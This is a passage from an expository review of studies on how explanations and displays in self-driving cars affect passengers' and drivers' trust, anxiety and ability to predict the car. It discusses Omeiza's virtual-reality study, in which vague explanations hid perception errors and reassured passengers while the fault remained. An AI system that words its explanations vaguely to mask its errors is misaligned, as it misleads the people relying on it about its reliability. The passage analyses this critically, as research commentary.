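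These figures apply when one rating changes and the other stays the same, but dangerous scenes were usually difficult too (correlation 0.69). In a scene one point higher on both, the two effects would nearly cancel out, lowering the share by only 1.4 percentage points.

Danger and difficulty also changed the effect of errors, mainly when only the reason was wrong. Each additional point of difficulty increased the loss of comfort from a wrong reason by 0.26 points, while each additional point of danger reduced that loss by 0.43 points, possibly because people were already uncomfortable in dangerous scenes and had less comfort to lose. The study used only 24 scenes, and the ratings of danger and difficulty were closely related, so another study should confirm this pattern before designers rely on it.

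### Vague explanations that hide errors

A designer could avoid obvious errors by making the explanations vague. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, compared vague and specific explanations with 39 people in a virtual-reality simulator. Each person took three automated rides of about four to five minutes. On one ride, the explanations were vague, calling traffic lights "traffic signs", pedestrians "road users", and everything from bicycles to cars a "vehicle". The other two rides had specific explanations. On one of them, 1 of the 22 explanations misidentified something. On the other, 12 of the 24 did, for instance by calling a pedestrian a cyclist or stating that a green light was switched off. The errors never affected the driving.

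| Average response | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety (1–7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Feeling of wanting to take over (1–7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses for confusion, anxiety or feeling unsafe | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

The vague explanations hid the errors. Passengers felt about as safe and as calm as they did with specific explanations that contained only one error. One passenger wrote that with general terms "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings". When half the specific explanations were wrong, anxiety was more than a point higher than on either of the other rides. Passengers also wanted to take over significantly more than on the vague ride, but not significantly more than on the ride with one error. Eye tracking showed no significant link between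 where passengers looked and how anxious they felt.

The abstract of the 2024 version states that vague explanations made passengers feel less safe, but the difference from the nearly accurate explanations was only 0.04 points. The version published in 2025 states instead that vague explanations did not make passengers feel safer.

Omeiza and colleagues did not specify how many perception errors the car made on the ride with vague explanations, and they did not need to, because the errors existed only in the wording of the explanations. That ride would have been exactly the same whether the car misidentified half of what it detected or nothing.

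The errors in the experiment were harmless by design, so the extra anxiety was arguably unnecessary. But a real car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may wrongly predict where she will be in two seconds. A passenger would have good reason to be anxious about that, and a vague explanation is dangerous because it would relieve the anxiety while the fault remained.

### Explanations without information

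If vague explanations work this well, an explanation might not need any content. Omeiza and colleagues cite research by Eiband and others in which placebo explanations, which give no real information, had positive effects similar to those of real explanations. That research used a nutrition app, not a car.

The message "Car is braking" is almost an empty explanation, since drivers are about to feel the braking anyway, and it didn't work like a placebo. Koo and colleagues report a significant increase in the car's ratings only for messages that gave the reason, and drivers who heard only that the car was braking ran off the road most often. The vague messages in the virtual-reality study seemed to work better, but that study had no ride without messages for comparison, so they may have reassured passengers or merely failed to alarm them.

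Both messages gave some information. An announcement of braking gives a second's warning, and from "traffic sign" a passenger at least learns that the car isn't stopping for a person. A better test would compare a true reason, silence, and a generic sentence that fits any stop, such as "Stopping for your safety". If the generic sentence raised trust as much as the true reason, the increase couldn't come from what people had learned about the car.

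### Relying too much on explanations

The clearest evidence of overtrust in explanations comes from outside driving. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes a study in which 11 AI professionals at Microsoft used two popular tools that chart which features of the data a model relies on. The tools sometimes helped them find missing data, but also made them more willing to deploy the model, even when they felt something was wrong. This happened even when the researchers had manipulated the charts to make no sense. A survey of about 200 other professionals found similar misplaced confidence.

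Results from other fields are mixed. Kaufman and colleagues cite one study in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway. They also cite evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance in some cases and increase it in others.

Errors in explanations may be easier to notice in driving than in most settings, because anyone who can drive and is watching the road can check whether there is a pedestrian or a cyclist ahead. Kaufman's participants evidently noticed such errors. But people who trust a car more may watch the road less, and Tekkesinoglu and colleagues warn that this can make it harder for them to take over safely. A driver looking at a phone would also have no reason to doubt an incorrect explanation that the car is braking for a cyclist.

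The closest thing to over-reliance in these driving experiments is the lane-keeping of the Stanford students who heard only "Car is braking". If Koo and colleagues are right about the cause, those drivers relied on the car to steer, which it did not do.

### Higher trust and better-calibrated trust

The cars in the Stanford and Michigan experiments handled every event correctly, so higher trust in them was reasonable. But neither team tested the explanations in a car that braked late, so the results don't show whether explanations would have raised trust less in such a car.

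Some studies did find better-calibrated trust. Omeiza and colleagues cite two 2019 studies by Kunze and others in which the car displayed its uncertainty. In one, an animated heartbeat helped people calibrate their trust and made them more aware of the situation. In the other, a display at the edge of the driver's vision reduced workload and improved takeovers. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues describe an experiment by Ayoub and others in which drivers quickly adjusted their trust when the car clearly showed its limitations.

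The displays in these studies changed with how well the car was handling the situation, whereas a spoken message such as "Obstacle ahead" sounds the same whether the car has detected the obstacle early or almost too late. An uncertainty display can still mislead, because it depends on the car's estimate of its own uncertainty. If the network misses a woman at a crossing and estimates that the road is clear, a display that shows uncertainty as a heartbeat will stay calm.

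Explanations may build less trust when a car drives badly. Kaufman and colleagues, citing a 2023 meta-analysis by Kaplan and others on trust in AI generally, say that trust is hard to achieve when a system performs poorly, even if it gives explanations. That is reassuring if people can see the poor performance, but a car that has misjudged a hazard may look normal until it fails to brake.

The experiments are also small and short. The Stanford comparison of messages with and without a reason had 32 people in each group, which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.7 standard deviations. The difference it found was smaller than that, and small studies that reach significance tend to overestimate the effect. In the four simulator experiments by Koo, Du, Kaufman, Omeiza and their colleagues, nobody spent much more than half an hour with the car. An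 owner has hundreds of hours to learn from the car's driving, and explanations may matter less by then. Only Koo's team measured how people drove. The other three teams mostly asked how people felt or what they would prefer, and none of those three let people take over.

### Scripted sentences and real networks

None of the explanations in these four experiments came from a network that was driving the car. Three of the teams wrote their explanations in advance. Omeiza's team used software in which a separate tree-based model predicted the car's action from the simulated scene and turned the steps behind its prediction into a sentence. When the prediction was wrong, the software used fixed rules and the simulator's record of the scene instead. The team then edited the sentences and added the errors.

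In Kaufman's experiment, a "correct" explanation is one that fits the scene, so it is plausible but not necessarily faithful. If a network stopped for brake lights but gave a pedestrian as its reason, passengers who could see the pedestrian would presumably respond as they did to the correct explanations. If it truthfully reported the brake lights, they might think it had given the wrong reason. In the experiment, a wrong reason cut the share of people willing to rely on the car by a third. A faithful explanation that reveals a real weakness could therefore reduce passengers' trust in the network.

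Current driving models also make errors that passengers could notice. In Yu, Feng and Elbaum's deliberately varied test scenes, 29 percent of the texts by Alpamayo 1.5 misdescribed the scene, which falls between the two error rates in the virtual-reality study. If passengers heard these texts, they would probably become anxious at the obvious mistakes but not notice when a plausible text was unfaithful.

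### Screens in commercial cars

Companies have been using explanatory displays for years. MIT Technology Review describes a test ride in an Uber self-driving car with what it calls a "pacifier" screen. The display showed the road from the car's point of view, with hazards in orange and red and safe areas in blue. The passenger, the researcher Upol Ehsan, found that the screen emphasized how strange the ride was instead of reassuring him. Kaufman and colleagues mention that Tesla and Waymo also have explanation interfaces, but their experiment didn't test either one.

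A robotaxi company could test its passenger screen by turning it off on randomly chosen rides. If passengers who rode with the screen on booked again more often, the company would know that the screen reassures people, but not whether it makes their trust more accurate.

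## Whether explanations help people predict the car

A robotaxi company can learn what reassures passengers by turning its screens on and off, but a safety driver needs to know what the car will do next. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, studied this using a real planner with real faults. They installed the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) in a Motional robotaxi. CW-Net makes a planner score its candidate trajectories through named concepts. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel on a private track while a display showed the concepts and the planned trajectory in real time.

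### Three misunderstood stops

In one test, the car stopped near a pickup zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the display indicated vehicles parked nearby. A driver who thinks the zone caused the stop would expect the car to stop there even when no vehicles are parked nearby, while one who accepts the display's explanation would expect that it may stop beside parked vehicles anywhere.

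This is the weakest of the three cases because the team used the variant of CW-Net in which the concepts have no effect on the plan. Repeating the car's approach without the vehicles there would test whether they caused the stop.

In the second case, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped again. Tomov writes that the explanation made it easier for them to understand, predict and eventually fix the behavior.

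Removing the cone shows that the driver was wrong, but it doesn't prove that the planner had registered a vehicle. The researchers could have removed the cone without any display, so the display mainly helped by giving them a reason to try it.

In the third case, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, and the driver assumed the planner was responding to the cyclist. But the driver then noticed that the value for "close to cyclist" stayed low, and became more cautious around the cyclist. Later analysis showed that the planner had been choosing trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency braking system had stopped the car each time.

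MIT News attributes the fault to a model that "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist". But according to The Rundown, the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, and only the planner lacked this input. Retraining the detector would therefore not have fixed the fault.

### Good reasons to trust the car less

The cyclist case is an example of an explanation that rightly lowers trust. The car's behavior looked perfect, so a driver who judged it only by its stops would have had little reason to worry. Some invented numbers show how misleading this can be. Suppose a planner brakes for 99 of every 100 cyclists, and the emergency system stops the car in 95 percent of the cases the planner misses. The car then fails to stop for one cyclist in 2,000. If the planner ignores cyclists altogether, the car relies on the emergency system every time and fails to stop for one in 20.

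The second car is 100 times as dangerous, but a driver who watches it approach a cyclist ten times has a 60 percent chance of seeing it stop every time, if the approaches are independent. An explanation can reveal that one of the two layers of protection is missing before the other layer fails.

The driver's loss of trust was warranted because it came from a real defect in the planner. In the experiment by Kaufman's team, people lost confidence in a car that always drove correctly. A driver on the road can't easily tell these situations apart. CW-Net's classifier misses about a quarter of real occurrences on average, so the low value for "close to cyclist" might have been a classification error. The low value justified caution, but the later analysis was needed to establish that the planner was defective.

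The case also shows that an explanation of the planner doesn't explain the whole car. The display contained no information about the emergency brakes, so a driver who thought it was complete would have wrongly predicted every time that the car would keep going. The driver's original belief gave the wrong reason for the stop but correctly predicted that the car would stop. The driver came to understand the risk better, but not to predict the car better, although MIT News presents the case as an example of better prediction. To predict when and how hard the car would brake, the driver also needed to know about the backup system.

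These track tests had very few drivers and no comparison group that drove the same car without the display. A driver who has watched the car stop at the same place several times can predict the next stop there without any explanation. The tests are useful for showing what can happen, but they can't show how often CW-Net would correct a driver's mistake.

### How explanations changed people's beliefs

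Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study of the three cases with 120 people. People who saw the explanations rated their agreement with the driver's wrong belief at 3.37 on average, compared with 5.46 without explanations. The difference is 1.58 standard deviations (Cohen's d), about twice the usual threshold for a large effect. The effects for the individual cases were 0.83 for the parked vehicles, 1.04 for the cone and 1.39 for the cyclist. The combined effect can be larger than all three because a person's average over several answers varies less by chance than a single answer does.

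The effect is less impressive than its size suggests, because someone who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" has practically been told whether a cone caused the stop. The study therefore shows that people understood and believed the labels. People must do both for an explanation to help, but neither requires much insight into how the planner works.

Kenny and colleagues dropped a fourth case because the concept on the display had not caused the car's behavior, but the explanation swayed participants in that case too. Participants evidently could not reliably tell a true cause from a false one. In the other three cases, believing the display led them to the right answer because the display was correct.

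The researchers chose the three cases after they knew what had happened. Each involved a wrong first belief and a correction that the team accepted, and an explanation can help most in such cases. On an ordinary drive, the driver may have guessed correctly and the display may be wrong. Suppose drivers correctly guess the reason for 40 percent of unexpected stops but always believe the display instead. They will understand the car better only if the display is right more than 40 percent of the time. Three selected cases aren't enough to estimate how often the display is right.

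To measure how much the explanation's content matters, researchers could show some participants a concept from a different stop. If they dropped the driver's belief as readily as the other participants did, the effect would come mostly from seeing any alternative explanation, true or not.

### Predictions from Las Vegas recordings

Two online studies in the *Nature* version of September 2026 come closer to testing prediction. According to The Rundown, one had nine experts from Motional and 30 nonexperts. The other used recordings from public roads around Las Vegas and analyzed the answers of 99 people who had passed attention checks. MIT News calls the simulation studies larger. They were larger than the track tests, but each had fewer people than the 2024 study.

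The 99-person study compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. This is a better comparison than a blank screen, because any extra display might make people pay more attention. The researchers reported that concept explanations helped people predict the car's behavior, including during surprising events. MIT News describes the improvement in the Las Vegas studies as significant but doesn't give its size, and a statistically significant improvement can still be too small to matter to a driver.

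A person was driving the car when the team recorded the videos, so the planner didn't cause the movements in them. If participants had to predict those movements, the concepts may have helped by describing the traffic, such as a stopped truck, even if they weren't faithful to the planner. If participants instead had to predict what the planner would have done, the result is better evidence that CW-Net helps people understand the planner.

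Predicting with the display switched on is also easier than predicting without it. Participants in the *OCTET* study had to predict without help, which tests whether people have learned something general. For example, a safety driver who has understood the cyclist fault should expect trouble with a cyclist on a different road. Knowing that the planner once registered a phantom vehicle beside a cone is less helpful, because the driver can't use it to predict where the next phantom will appear.

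Even a correct prediction helps a driver only if it comes early enough. Drivers needed time to interpret the displayed probabilities, according to the project's page, as cited by The Rundown. If this takes two seconds at 6 meters per second, the car travels 12 meters, which is more than the distance to the pedestrian crossing in the running example. Engineers reviewing a recording can take as long as they need and then test their interpretation, as the researchers did with the cone, so the case for CW-Net is stronger for engineers than for drivers.

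### Taking over when the car gives no warning

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested drivers' responses to silent failures, in which a car misses a hazard and doesn't ask the driver to take over. Their 48 participants were experienced drivers who owned or knew cars with driver assistance. In the simulator, each drove with one of four versions of a windshield display:

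| Display | What the driver could see | Sign of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | The road only | None |
| Detections | Colored boxes and labels on detected objects | A hazard without a box |
| Planned path | A green line for the next 3 to 5 seconds and a shaded stopping zone | A path that runs into the hazard |
| Both | Boxes and planned path | Either or both |

The scenarios included a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a construction zone and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. In the last of these, the parked vehicle was visible from about 70 meters away. At 50 km/h, that gives an attentive driver about five seconds to prepare for someone who might be hidden behind it.

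Showing the car's detections improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, while showing its intentions built the most trust. A company that chose its display by trust ratings could therefore end up with one that does less for awareness. The displays appeared to improve takeovers by raising awareness. The evidence for that role of awareness is weaker than the evidence about the displays, because the researchers assigned the displays but could only measure awareness, which drivers reported themselves. Drivers who had just taken over successfully may have rated their awareness more highly. The groups were also small, with 12 people per display if they were equal in size.

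Neither display would suit every fault. In the case of the cyclist on Motional's track, a display of detections would probably have reassured a driver, because the perception system had detected the cyclist and would have drawn a box. A display of the planned path should have revealed the danger, because that path led to a collision. If the perception system misses a pedestrian completely, both displays can reveal the failure, but a driver who sees only detections has to notice that a box is missing.

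The researchers prepared these displays in advance, leaving out boxes or redrawing paths to represent failures. Unlike CW-Net's explanations, the displays did not come from a network that was driving. The study therefore tests how people respond to accurate information about a fault, but it can't show how often a real system would provide it.

Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which projecting the planned path onto the windshield improved takeovers during silent failures. Other results suggest the benefit depends on the kind of failure. In *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues studied drivers in a simulated car under attacks meant to make its driving system fail. In their preliminary results, explanations appeared to improve drivers' awareness more for some types of attack than for others.

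Telling people about a system's weaknesses may also have little effect on what they do. In a survey for a doctoral thesis, DeGuzman (2023) found that among drivers who had used driver assistance, knowledge of its limitations had no significant effect on their trust or intention to rely on it. DeGuzman then compared training videos about the system's limitations with videos about the driver's responsibility, and found few differences in their effects.

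These null results concern general knowledge and stated intentions, so they don't rule out a benefit from a display that reveals a fault as it happens. The safety driver on Motional's track became more cautious after a display revealed a fault. But that driver was a professional whose job was to watch for faults. An ordinary owner who learned that the planner ignored cyclists might still wait for the car to brake, particularly if it had always stopped before.
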